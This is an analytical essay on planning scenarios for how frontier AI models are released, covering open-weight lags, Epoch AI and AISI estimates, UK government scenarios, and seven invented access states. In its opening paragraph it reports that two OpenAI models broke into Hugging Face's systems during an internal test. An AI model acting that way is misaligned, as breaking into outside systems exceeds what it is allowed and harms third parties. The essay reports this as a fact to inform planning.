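Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that leading companies do not always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Unreleased models can still affect people outside the company. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, and the other was more capable, according to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack*. Anyone worried about accidents inside AI companies should therefore look at the most capable model, released or not. The health ministry with the appointment system has little reason to, because it doesn't need the strongest model.

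Under the second rule, the planner has to specify which capability matters. Suppose the law firm needs only a model as good as GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025. In April 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index, so the firm can download a model that is good enough. A company that tests the security of banks may need the skills of Mythos 5.2, and it has to apply to Anthropic for access. The rule is informative because its result depends on the capability, but this also makes the result hard to fit into one line of a scenario.

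Actual use is the hardest of the three to measure. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. But the two figures are months apart, and the OpenAI figure leaves out ChatGPT, so they don't show that open-weight models had overtaken closed ones. It is also unclear how to classify Fireworks' customers, since the models are downloadable but the customers only query them through an API.

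The distribution of use is also a poor guide to misuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Such an attack can do a lot of damage while hardly changing the distribution of use.

### How Epoch AI records release levels

Planners who want to apply these rules to real models need data. Epoch AI keeps a database of 3,731 models with a field called "Model accessibility", which it has filled in for 2,881 of them. The field has six values:

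- **Unreleased:** the public has no way to use the model.
- **Hosted access (no API):** people can use it only through a hosted service. Inflection-1, a 2023 model from Inflection AI, is an example.
- **API access:** software can query it, and there may be a hosted service as well. Most leading closed models are here.
- **Open weights (non-commercial):** anyone can download it, but the licence forbids commercial use, as with Mistral Large 2.
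- **Open weights (restricted use):** anyone can download it, and the licence has other restrictions, as with Llama 3.1 405B.
- **Open weights (unrestricted):** anyone can download it and use it freely, as with Kimi K2.6.

Half of the values therefore distinguish between licences, and none covers staged release, published papers or fine-tuning access. Epoch AI records access to training code in a separate field, so no value is specific to fully open models.

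The most important omission for scenarios is vetted access. Epoch AI's definition counts a model that only approved organisations can use as unreleased, just like one that nobody outside the company has heard of. The field is useful for finding when a capability became downloadable, but it can't show whether the most capable models are reaching anyone outside the companies.

### The open-weight lag

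The second rule also has a version that measures time. For a capability c, the open-weight lag is

L(c) = t_open(c) − t_closed(c)

where t_open(c) is the date an open-weight model first reaches c, and t_closed(c) is the date any closed model first did. The first date should be the day people can download the weights, which may be later than the announcement. Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3 before publishing its weights.

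The lag can vary a lot between neighbouring values of c. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) scores 150.0, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 18, 2025) 153.5 and Kimi K2.6 (April 20, 2026) 151.6. If these were the only models, the lag for a score of 150 would be more than eight months, from GPT-5 to Kimi. For a score of 151 it would be five months, from Gemini to Kimi. For 153 the lag would still be unknown, and its minimum would grow every day until an open-weight model reached that score.

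That last case matters for forecasting because researchers can't measure a lag until open-weight models have reached the capability in question. Past lags are only a guide to how long open-weight models will take to match the newest closed models.

### The estimates

Epoch AI has estimated the lag several times, including twice with its general index and once for hacking, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also estimated it for hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives a figure from December.

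| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against earlier closed models | 93 days |

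Epoch AI's general index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. For the October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI tracked the best score of any model and the best open-weight score over time, and measured how long open-weight models took to catch up. It counted a model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, therefore counted as having caught up with GPT-4, which had 126, after about 14 months. On average, open-weight models needed 3.5 months to catch up, and the 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 months to 5.3.

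In May 2026 Epoch AI instead measured the gap for each day since January 1. It took the best open-weight model on that day, found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counted the days since then. To allow for noise, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is lenient, and the average lag would be six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright.

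The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling behind, because the two estimates cover different periods and use different methods, and four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval.

On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

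Both results showed a shorter lag for open-weight models than the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured in 2025. But closed models took one of their largest jumps in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat that jump. The longer lag that Barry found in October may partly reflect the jump, though the tests were different.

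Even within hacking, the lag differs by task. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly more than the 83.8% of the two-month-old Mythos 5. On a test of writing code to exploit flaws, it scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The lag would be almost zero for a software company that wants to find its own bugs, but still large for a criminal who wants working exploits.

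The choice of benchmark can also change the trend. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that open models' lag behind the frontier would reach zero on 3 December. When Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed just under five months the whole time.

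### Why the true lag is probably longer

Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers do more to tune them for benchmarks whose questions are public. In 2026 their lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Some of that difference may come from how the models are tested. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can lower a model's scores.

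Unreleased models also make the measured lag too small. Outsiders usually date a closed model's capability from its release, but the company had the capability earlier. If it kept the model to itself for h months, then

true lag = measured lag + h

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners on April 7, 2026, and released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. For the abilities the two models share, the lag before open-weight models catch up is two months shorter if counted from June instead of April. The lag actually began earlier still, when Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview. Developers of open-weight models may also hold theirs back, but that does not offset Anthropic's delay, because the lag ends only when people can download the weights.

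Outsiders have little chance of measuring h. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a high level of access to Anthropic when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research in October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help its competitors.

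The right starting date depends on the question. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. That time starts only when the developer gives defenders access. If the concern is a company's advantage over everyone else, the lag should start on the day the model first worked.

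### What a lag of four months means

A lag in months doesn't show how much worse open-weight models are. That also depends on how fast AI is improving. METR measures progress by the length of tasks, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If this length doubles every d months and open-weight models are L months behind, the best closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

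r = 2^(L/d)

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. At that rate, a four-month lag means a factor of about 2.2 (2^(4/3.6)), compared with only about 1.5 if the doubling time is seven months. The slower rate is realistic for earlier years, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days, about six and a half months, for its whole data set.

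| Lag | Factor if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 10.1 | 3.3 |

Suppose the best closed model can do 20 hours of programming work and open-weight models are four months behind. The best open-weight model can then do about nine hours in the fast world and more than thirteen in the slow world. If progress sped up from the slow rate to the fast one, open-weight developers would have to cut their lag to about two months to keep the closed model's lead at a factor of 1.5. A scenario that specifies only a four-month lag could therefore describe either world.

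Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes the same calculation with a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, which gives a factor of 1.74. A doubling time of 3.6 months would give 2.3. For hacking, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* finds that task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that Z.ai's GLM-5 was also 5.7 months behind, so the factor is 2.

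The factor matters less to users whose tasks are short. Mozilla points out that either kind of model can do a job of under eight hours. If checking a contract takes a lawyer two hours, the law firm gains nothing from a model's ability to do 20-hour jobs, although it may still care about accuracy.

The budget for running a model can matter more than the lag. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the length of task GPT-5.3 Codex could do rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the tasks it had failed were rerun with a budget of 10 million tokens. Open-weight models are often much cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a weaker but cheaper model could make up part of the difference by running it for longer or trying more often, though some models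 stalled on AISI's simulated network however many tokens they used.

### Two coordinates for a world

A scenario can keep most of this information with two coordinates of three values each:

- **How developers offer their most capable models:** internal only, to vetted users, or to the public.
- **How soon open weights follow:** after more than 12 months, within 12 months, or at once.

The rule about the most capable model gives the first coordinate, and the rule about the most open level for a given capability gives the second. Neither coordinate covers actual use, which scenario writers can treat separately. The UK Government Office for Science, for example, makes adoption its own critical uncertainty.

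"Internal only" is more useful if it is reserved for worlds where companies keep their best models to themselves as a lasting practice. Companies test every model before they release it, so they nearly always have a stronger one inside, and a strict reading would give this value to almost any world. "At once" should also allow for a short delay, and a month is short enough for most plans. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, about a month after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and Epoch AI rated the two level. This parity lasted until September, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

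The values of each coordinate have a clear order, unlike the release levels in a typology, but it may still be impossible to say which of two whole worlds is more open. For example, the public might be able to use the best models in one world but wait two years for open weights to follow, while in another only vetted users can use the best models but open weights follow within months.

Late 2026 has different positions for general and for hacking capability:

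| Capability | How developers offer the most capable models | How soon open weights follow |
|---|---|---|
| General | To the public | Within 12 months |
| Hacking | To vetted users | Within 12 months |

For general capability, anyone who pays can use Fable 5.2, and published estimates of the lag range from about three to six months. The placement would change if companies were withholding much stronger models for long periods, which outsiders can't rule out. The second value is also somewhat uncertain. If the estimate of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks is right, and companies hold their models for another two months before release, the true lag is 10 to 12 months, close to the boundary.

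The American models that are best at hacking are available only to a few hundred approved organisations, according to ORF Middle East. Developers of open-weight models can restrict access too. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, as Axios reported in August, and by October Epoch AI was ranking it as the best open-weight model for hacking. The value of this variable could still change for the newest skills. If no open-weight model matches Mythos Preview at hacking by April 7, 2027, open-weight models will be more than 12 months behind at that level of skill.

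An open-weight model can still do harm even if it lags behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Mozilla's programmers had already published the fixes in Firefox's code, so the model only had to work out which flaws they repaired.

The boundary need not be set at 12 months. A year is a familiar planning period, but every published estimate of the lag for late 2026 falls on the same side of it. A six-month boundary would separate general capability, where the lag is about three or four months, from hacking, where it is about six or seven. The same lag also represents a larger capability gap when progress is faster. A 12-month lag is a factor of about 3 in task length at the slower rate above and about 10 at the faster one.

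Planners can set the boundary between short and long lags by how long their own response takes. A power company that needs nine months to replace vulnerable equipment would set it at nine months. With a lag of seven months, attackers could have the new abilities two months before the company finishes, even if the company had access to the best closed model from the first day.

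## Building access states into a scenario set

Scenario writers can describe access by how developers offer their most capable models and how soon open weights follow. They also have to specify how fast AI is improving and how governments are responding, and some combinations are contradictory. For example, if governments stop companies from publishing the weights of the best models, nobody can download those weights on release day. Writers can use morphological analysis to find such conflicts before drafting the scenarios.

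### How the method works

Analysts start by choosing a few factors and listing the values each could take, in words rather than numbers. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, compares this to making a typology with more than the usual two dimensions. Each combination takes one value from each factor, so seven factors with six values each give 6⁷ = 279,936 combinations.

Nobody can read that many descriptions, so analysts compare the values in pairs and ask whether both could be true in the same world. Seven factors with six values each make 21 pairs of factors, each with 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of values, for a total of 756 questions. Answering them is tedious but feasible, and a single "no" rules out every combination that contains the pair, which in this example is 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations.

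*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) distinguishes three reasons for ruling out a combination of values. A logical contradiction depends only on what the values mean. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters in the 1990s, a policy of giving everyone in the country shelters of the same quality contradicted a priority of building only in the largest cities, whatever the facts about bombs or budgets. An empirical judgment depends on how the world works. A Japanese study of disasters ruled out a strategy of preventing earthquakes because nobody can do that yet. A normative constraint excludes what the group considers wrong or unwise, as when Swedish fire chiefs objected to giving rescue services expensive equipment without the training to use it.

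When someone reopens the analysis a few years later, a logical contradiction will still hold unless somebody has redefined one of the values, but an empirical judgment may be out of date. Normative constraints are risky because the worlds planners dislike most are often the ones they need to prepare for. Ritchey advises analysts to write down the reason for each exclusion immediately, since people who weren't in the room will ask about it.

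The answers can also be scores on a scale. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of long-term technological futures, used a scale from 0 to 3 and kept only the pairs that scored 2 or 3. A language model supplied arguments, but people made the judgments. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, rate pairs from −3 to 3 and average the ratings within each combination. In one of their examples, companies from other industries enter an electricity market, but few customers switch supplier and technology changes slowly. The three pairs score −3, −3 and 3, so the combination averages −1.

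An average can hide a contradiction, though. A combination with one impossible pair and two excellent ones would score (−3 + 3 + 3)/3 = 1, which is higher than the score of many combinations that could happen. Seeve and Vilkkumaa mention scoring an impossible pair as minus infinity, which rules out any combination containing it. Analysts can then use the average to compare the rest.

Besides consistency, *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) requires a scenario to be plausible, relevant to the organisation's concerns and challenging to its usual expectations. It also requires the scenarios in a set to differ in structure. The paper notes that morphological analysis produces end states but not the events that lead to them, so writers have to work out those events.

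### The first British set

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) applies this method to AI. The office developed the scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, and published them in April 2025. It grouped 27 initial uncertainties into five, one of which was "ownership, access, and constraints".

The two extreme outcomes for access were "controlled access" and "open access". Under controlled access, big technology companies own most AI and people reach it through APIs. Investment per model is high, models need a lot of computing power, and data and chips are scarce. Under open access, there are more start-ups, more open source and more people running models on their own machines. Investment and computing needs are lower, and nothing limits the supply of data and chips. The variable covered much more than release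 levels from the start, so a world with plentiful chips and no open-weight models would fit neither description.

Five factors with two values each give 32 combinations. Each pair of values that experts reject rules out eight of these (2³), although earlier rejections may already have removed some of the eight. Thirteen combinations, about 41%, survived, and the experts chose the final five from them.

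The experts also said that controlled access fits best with higher capability, because few companies have the money and computing power that advanced models need. They said open access fits best with lower capability, because slower progress gives open-source developers time to catch up. Yet the final five scenarios include Unpredictable Advanced AI, which combines the highest capability with open access, and AI Disappoints, which combines the lowest capability with controlled access. Including such scenarios is reasonable, because a combination that fits poorly can still be possible, and a set made only of the best fits would mostly repeat what the experts already expected.

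The Government Office for Science calls its two-ended axes an "unrealistically binary simplification". It needed them to reach a manageable number of scenarios and planned to restore the detail afterwards. In the final scores, which run from 1 to 5, it did so for four of the five uncertainties. Capability, for instance, takes the values 1, 3, 4 and 5. Access is still scored only at the extremes, with 5 in two scenarios and 1 in three.

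### What the 2026 access scale measures

On the "Distribution and model access" scale, a score of 1 means that frontier development is "monopolised by a few companies and countries", and a score of 5 means that the best systems are "affordable and accessible to all". The June 2026 scenario set uses the scores in between. The table gives all five scores, along with the Government Office for Science's description of each world.

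| Scenario | Access score | Leading developers | Open-weight models | Price and public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | US narrowly ahead, China increasingly competitive | Gap has narrowed | Competition on price makes AI widely affordable |
| Open Frontier | 5 | Many companies in the US, Europe and China | Gap has narrowed significantly | Prices are affordable, but a shortage of computing power limits use of closed systems |
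| Augmented Growth | 3 | Several US companies | Gap has partly narrowed | A shortage of computing power limits access to the most capable systems |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | Two US companies | About 18 months behind | Affordable for most uses, very expensive for some research |
| Take-Off | 2 | A US public-private partnership | Notable developers have stopped releasing them, and they lag further behind | The US government comes first, allies some months later and the public months after that |

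The scale combines at least four things: how concentrated the market is, how far open-weight models lag, what AI costs, and whether the public can use the best systems. Slow Burn and Augmented Growth both score 3 but differ on some of these. In Slow Burn, a health ministry that wants an appointment system can make suppliers compete for the contract. In Augmented Growth, the ministry may have the money but still not get enough computing power, because it is scarce and organisations have to choose where to use it.

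Take-Off has a higher access score than Transformation Economy, even though in Take-Off the US government controls the best systems and the public uses ones about six months behind. In Transformation Economy, most users rely on the leading systems themselves. Market concentration doesn't explain the scores, since Take-Off's single partnership is at least as concentrated as Transformation Economy's two companies.

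Such scores are hard to check because no test is attached to them, and this makes small errors easy to make. For example, an annex to the 2026 scenarios says that the access score rose from 1 in AI Disappoints to 2 in its successor, Slow Burn, but the score given in Slow Burn itself is 3.

There is still a good case for the composite. The office wrote the scenarios for every department, and most officials who use them don't need to know how many months open-weight models lag. For an official working on pensions, a rough idea of whether few or many actors control AI may be enough. Six scores also fit on one radar chart, so workshop participants can see a whole scenario at once. And the composite's parts tend to move together, since very expensive training runs leave fewer companies at the frontier and make it harder for open-weight developers to keep up.

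Departments can also adapt the framework. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, redefined access as the infrastructure and capability to deploy AI at scale, together with the dependencies this creates. That definition is closer to a health service's concerns, but it has little to do with release levels.

The department also assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which have access scores of 3, 1 and 2. This meant dropping Open Frontier, the only scenario with an access score of 5. The department therefore never tested its plans against a world in which a hospital could easily replace a closed model with an open-weight one. It may have had good reasons for this choice, but a combined scale makes such a side effect easy to miss.

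### Seven access states

Combining the two coordinates can give a more specific variable, as in this illustration with invented names. Each coordinate has three values, which gives nine pairs, but two are impossible. If an open-weight model matches the best closed model at once, anyone can download a model as good as the best, whatever the closed companies do with theirs. So "at once" can't go with "internal only" or "to vetted users", and seven states remain.

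Each access state needs a test that an outsider could apply on a given date. Two questions are enough: who can use the best models on that date, and how old is the closed model that the best downloadable model matches in capability?

| Access state | Best models | Open weights follow | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked labs | Internal only | After more than 12 months | No customer can use the best models, and no downloadable model matches what the companies had a year ago |
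| Brief secret | Internal only | Within 12 months | No customer can use the best models, but a downloadable model matches what the companies had a year ago |
| Closed circle | To vetted users | After more than 12 months | Only approved customers can use the best models, and no downloadable model matches the best of a year ago |
| Head start | To vetted users | Within 12 months | Only approved customers can use the best models, but a downloadable model matches the best of a year ago |
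| Rental only | To the public | After more than 12 months | Anyone who pays can use the best models, but no downloadable model matches the best of a year ago |
| Fast followers | To the public | Within 12 months | Anyone who pays can use the best models, and a downloadable model matches the best of a year ago but not the best of a month ago |
| Open parity | To the public | At once | A downloadable model matches the best closed model of a month ago |

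By these tests, general AI in late 2026 is in the Fast followers state and hacking is in Head start. Anyone applying the tests has to name the capability first and should preferably use private questions, since open-weight models tend to do better on public ones. The tests for Locked labs and Brief secret are the weakest because outsiders can't compare a downloadable model with one they have never seen. Those two tests depend on what companies disclose or what auditors may publish.

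The two coordinates together give a partial order that ranks 18 of the 21 pairs of states. Brief secret can't be ranked against Closed circle or Rental only, and Head start can't be ranked against Rental only.

By the same tests, the British scenario Transformation Economy is Rental only, because its open-weight models are about 18 months behind. Take-Off, another of the British scenarios, is probably Closed circle, although the office gives no figure for its open-weight lag. Rental only ranks above Closed circle, so the two worlds rank in the opposite order to their access scores.

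The seven states have the advantage that their omissions are clear, but they do no better than the British scale at separating Slow Burn from Augmented Growth. Both scenarios are probably Fast followers, because they differ mainly in price and in the supply of computing power, which neither coordinate covers. A planner who cares about cost would have to add it as another factor.

### From 63 combinations to 58

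The next step is to combine access with other factors. Two are enough for an illustration. The first is the pace of capability progress, which can slow, continue or take off, as in the British scenarios of 2026. The second is government policy, with three values:

- **None:** governments leave release decisions to the companies.
- **Review before release:** a developer has to submit a frontier model for government review before anyone outside the company can use it.
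- **Ban on publishing frontier weights:** no leading developer anywhere can publish the weights of a model at the frontier, and governments enforce this successfully.

A ban of this kind would still let companies publish weaker models. Özcan and colleagues think governments might adopt a similar tiered policy, encouraging open weights up to some capability level and protecting the most advanced models as national security assets. Open weights could therefore still follow within 12 months, once a model was no longer at the frontier.

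"Government" here means the governments that have power over the leading developers, mainly those of the United States and China. The British scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against them. Planners elsewhere need to leave out their own government's actions too, because they can't use a scenario to test a policy that is already part of it.

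Seven states, three paces and three policies give 7 × 3 × 3 = 63 combinations. Of the 51 pairs of values to check, two fail, and both involve Open parity.

Open parity contradicts the ban by definition, because anyone can download a model as good as the best within a month under open parity, and the ban means nobody can publish such a model. The contradiction depends on the words "anywhere" and "successfully" in the ban's definition. If the value were only "a ban", somebody in another country might still publish frontier weights, or steal them and put them online, so ruling out the combination would require an empirical judgment about enforcement. The first British set treats a leak of frontier models as a "wildcard", a radical event that is possible but unlikely. The same treatment makes sense here, and planners can take a scenario with a working ban and ask what would happen if the weights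 leaked.

Excluding Open parity under take-off is a judgment that people can reasonably reject. The Government Office for Science expects very rapid progress to come from leading companies with vast amounts of data and computing power, which would give them more control over access. In its Take-Off scenario, notable developers stop releasing open weights to protect the weights and limit misuse. Rapid progress also makes parity harder. "At once" allows a delay of a month, but if the length of task that AI can do doubled every month, a model one month behind could only do tasks half as long.

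On the other side, the first British set paired the highest capability with open access in Unpredictable Advanced AI, so its experts evidently thought the combination possible. The 2026 annex also notes that the gap between open and closed models had shortened despite rapid progress. The developer that set off the rapid progress might also believe in open release. The case for excluding the combination seems somewhat stronger, mainly because a government that saw a take-off coming would have strong reason to keep the weights from its rivals. But the combination is not contradictory, and any record of the analysis should include that point.

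The grid shows what happens to the nine combinations that include Open parity:

| Pace of progress | No policy | Review before release | Ban on frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Keep | Keep | Exclude (contradiction) |
| Continues | Keep | Keep | Exclude (contradiction) |
| Takes off | Exclude (judgment) | Exclude (judgment) | Exclude (both) |

Each reason excludes three combinations, and one combination is excluded by both, so together they exclude five (3 + 3 − 1) and leave 58. Someone who rejects the judgment about take-off would exclude only three and keep 60.

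This analysis keeps 92% of its combinations, whereas Ritchey reports that most analyses keep between 1% and 10%. Models of long-term futures often keep a large share, because few developments can be ruled out with certainty. The percentage also depends on the layout. If the two access coordinates were separate factors, the analysis would start from 3⁴ = 81 combinations and still end with 58, or 72%. In either layout the method does little to narrow the choice, and it mainly provides a list of reasons that others can challenge.

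Ritchey suggests that analysts can merge neighbouring values that get the same answers throughout an analysis, because the distinction between them has no effect. Six of the seven states pass every check, so by this rule they should become one.

Finer grades would preserve some of the distinctions. Ritchey uses a middle grade for pairs that are possible but unlikely or far-fetched. Slow progress might get that grade when paired with "Rental only", but not with "Fast followers", because the Government Office for Science thinks a slowdown may help open-weight developers catch up.

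A better defence is that the states exist to test plans, and two states that are equally consistent with everything else can still require different plans. Suppose a power company wants to use the best models to find flaws in its own systems. In Closed circle it can apply for access and has more than a year before attackers can download anything similar. In Locked labs it can't use those models at all. An organisation whose plans would be the same in two states should merge those states, whatever the result of the consistency checks.

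### Choosing a few scenarios

Fifty-eight worlds are too many for a workshop to discuss. Seeve and Vilkkumaa, who applied their method for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, look for the smallest group of combinations that includes every value of every factor at least once, so that no value the experts thought worth listing is dropped unnoticed. If several groups are equally small, the two researchers prefer the one whose least consistent combination is as consistent as possible.

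The smallest group must have at least as many members as the longest factor has values. With seven access states, that means seven scenarios, while three to five is the usual number because people find it hard to compare more. One way out is to cover the values of the two coordinates instead of all seven states. Every factor then has three values, and three scenarios can cover them all:

1. **Open parity**, slow progress and no policy.
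2. **Head start**, continued progress and review before release.
3. **Locked labs**, take-off and a ban on publishing frontier weights.

These three scenarios differ from one another on every factor, but the factors change together. From the first scenario to the third, progress gets faster, policy gets stricter and access gets narrower. If a plan works in the first and fails in the third, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Participants may also conclude that these changes always occur together.

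A fourth scenario can break the pattern. One example is Rental only with continued progress and no policy, which combines wide public access with a long open-weight lag caused by the market rather than a ban. It has the same access state and pace as Transformation Economy. Setting it at the slow pace would isolate the effect of the lag better, because the lag would then be its only difference from the first scenario, but participants might find the two hard to tell apart.

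The second and fourth scenarios make a useful contrast because their access states can't be ranked. Under Rental only, the health ministry can build its appointment system on the best model, but if the supplier cuts it off, it would have to fall back on a model it can download and run itself, and all of those are more than a year behind. Under Head start, the ministry may not qualify for the best model, but it can download one that matches the best of a year ago. Head start is probably safer for an appointment system, even though it gives the public less access to the best models. A small company that sells research reports and needs the best model would prefer Rental only.

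*Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* warns against sets in which every scenario stays close to business as usual, and against sets that mix mild and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. The four scenarios avoid the first fault but come closer to the second, since two are extreme and none uses Fast followers, the present state of general AI. Planners who want a baseline can add a fifth scenario with Fast followers, continued progress and no policy. The set would still lack Closed circle and Brief secret. A company that depends on vetted access might replace Head start with Closed circle, but the set would then cover open weights that follow within 12 months only if it included the baseline.

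The writers still have to explain how each world came about, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out. For Locked labs, they might start from late 2026, when anyone who pays can use the best general models. The first coordinate can change quickly, but the second, the lag of open-weight models, takes longer. If the last open-weight model to keep up came out in January 2029, four months behind closed models, it would match those from September 2028. The lag would then pass 12 months in September 2029 at the earliest, which leaves just enough time for a scenario set in 2030. The writers also have to account for models that people downloaded before the ban, such as Kimi K2.6. The health ministry could run its appointment system on one of these while the companies kept far better models to themselves.

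## What is lost when the states are reduced to open and closed

A planner could replace the seven access states with "open" and "closed", which are familiar and quicker to explain. "Open" would cover the four states in which open weights follow at once or within 12 months: Brief secret, Head start, Fast followers and Open parity. "Closed" would cover the three in which open weights take longer: Locked labs, Closed circle and Rental only.

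### The case for two values

Publishing weights is the one step a developer cannot undo, and people who disagree about much else accept this. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open weights, concedes that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, agrees that nobody can withdraw them. If a scenario can record only one fact about access, a good choice is whether new abilities soon become impossible to withdraw.

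Using only "open" and "closed" also keeps the scenario set small. A workshop can handle three to five scenarios, so at least two of the seven states would be left out anyway. Participants can remember "open" and "closed" without a handout, but they would probably have to look up how Closed circle differs from Head start.

Officials also divide models into open and closed. In August 2026 the White House reportedly exempted American open-weight models from a review that covers closed ones. Scenario writers who want to test such a rule have to use the same distinction.

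### When merging two states is harmless

These are good reasons to merge some states, but they don't show which ones. Merging two states is harmless only if every policy being tested performs equally well in both.

The table applies this test to four policies. A government might order developers to cut off users after an incident, require vetting for users of the most capable models, or pay universities to study the weights of leading models. A health ministry might rely on a foreign company's best model and keep a downloaded model as a fallback. The times in the table run from the day a closed model first reaches a capability, so an incident ten months later leaves less time to act than the table shows.

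| Access state | Label | Cut off users after an incident | Make vetting compulsory | Study weights outside the company | Rely on a foreign company's best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked labs | Closed | No customers to cut off | No customers to vet | Over a year behind | Impossible |
| Closed circle | Closed | Works for over a year | Developers already do it | Over a year behind | Only with approval; fallback over a year behind |
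| Rental only | Closed | Works for over a year | Keeps others out for over a year | Over a year behind | Possible; fallback over a year behind |
| Brief secret | Open | No customers to cut off | No customers to vet | Under a year behind | Impossible |
| Head start | Open | Works for under a year | Developers already do it | Under a year behind | Only with approval; fallback under a year behind |
| Fast followers | Open | Works for under a year | Keeps others out for under a year | Under a year behind | Possible; fallback under a year behind |
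| Open parity | Open | Fails within a month | Fails within a month | A month behind at most | Possible; fallback about as good |

No two rows are the same, so a planner who wants to test all four policies loses something by merging any of the states.

The two labels are enough for research on weights. Every open state lets a university study the weights of a model less than a year behind, and no closed state does. If the university doesn't mind whether the model is one month behind or eleven, its planners need only two values. Researchers care about this access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios, in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

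In the other three columns, the labels group the states badly. The policies in these columns have the same results in Locked labs, which is labeled closed, as in Brief secret, which is labeled open. Yet all three policies have different results in Locked labs than in Rental only, which is also labeled closed.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model even from customers who bought access through a reseller. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were shut down in June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, which resold the models, said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to the British broadcaster LBC.

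PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reports that the US restrictions in that episode also increased companies' interest in open alternatives. Because General AI was in the Fast followers state, those companies could switch to an open model only some months behind. Under Rental only, they would have had to accept one more than a year behind or stay with a supplier that might cut them off again.

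### What each word hides

Calling both Closed circle and Rental only "closed" leaves out who can use the best models in each. In Closed circle, a power company that wants to find flaws in its own systems has to apply for access. In Rental only, it can pay for access without applying, but so can an attacker, who will then try to get round the safeguards.

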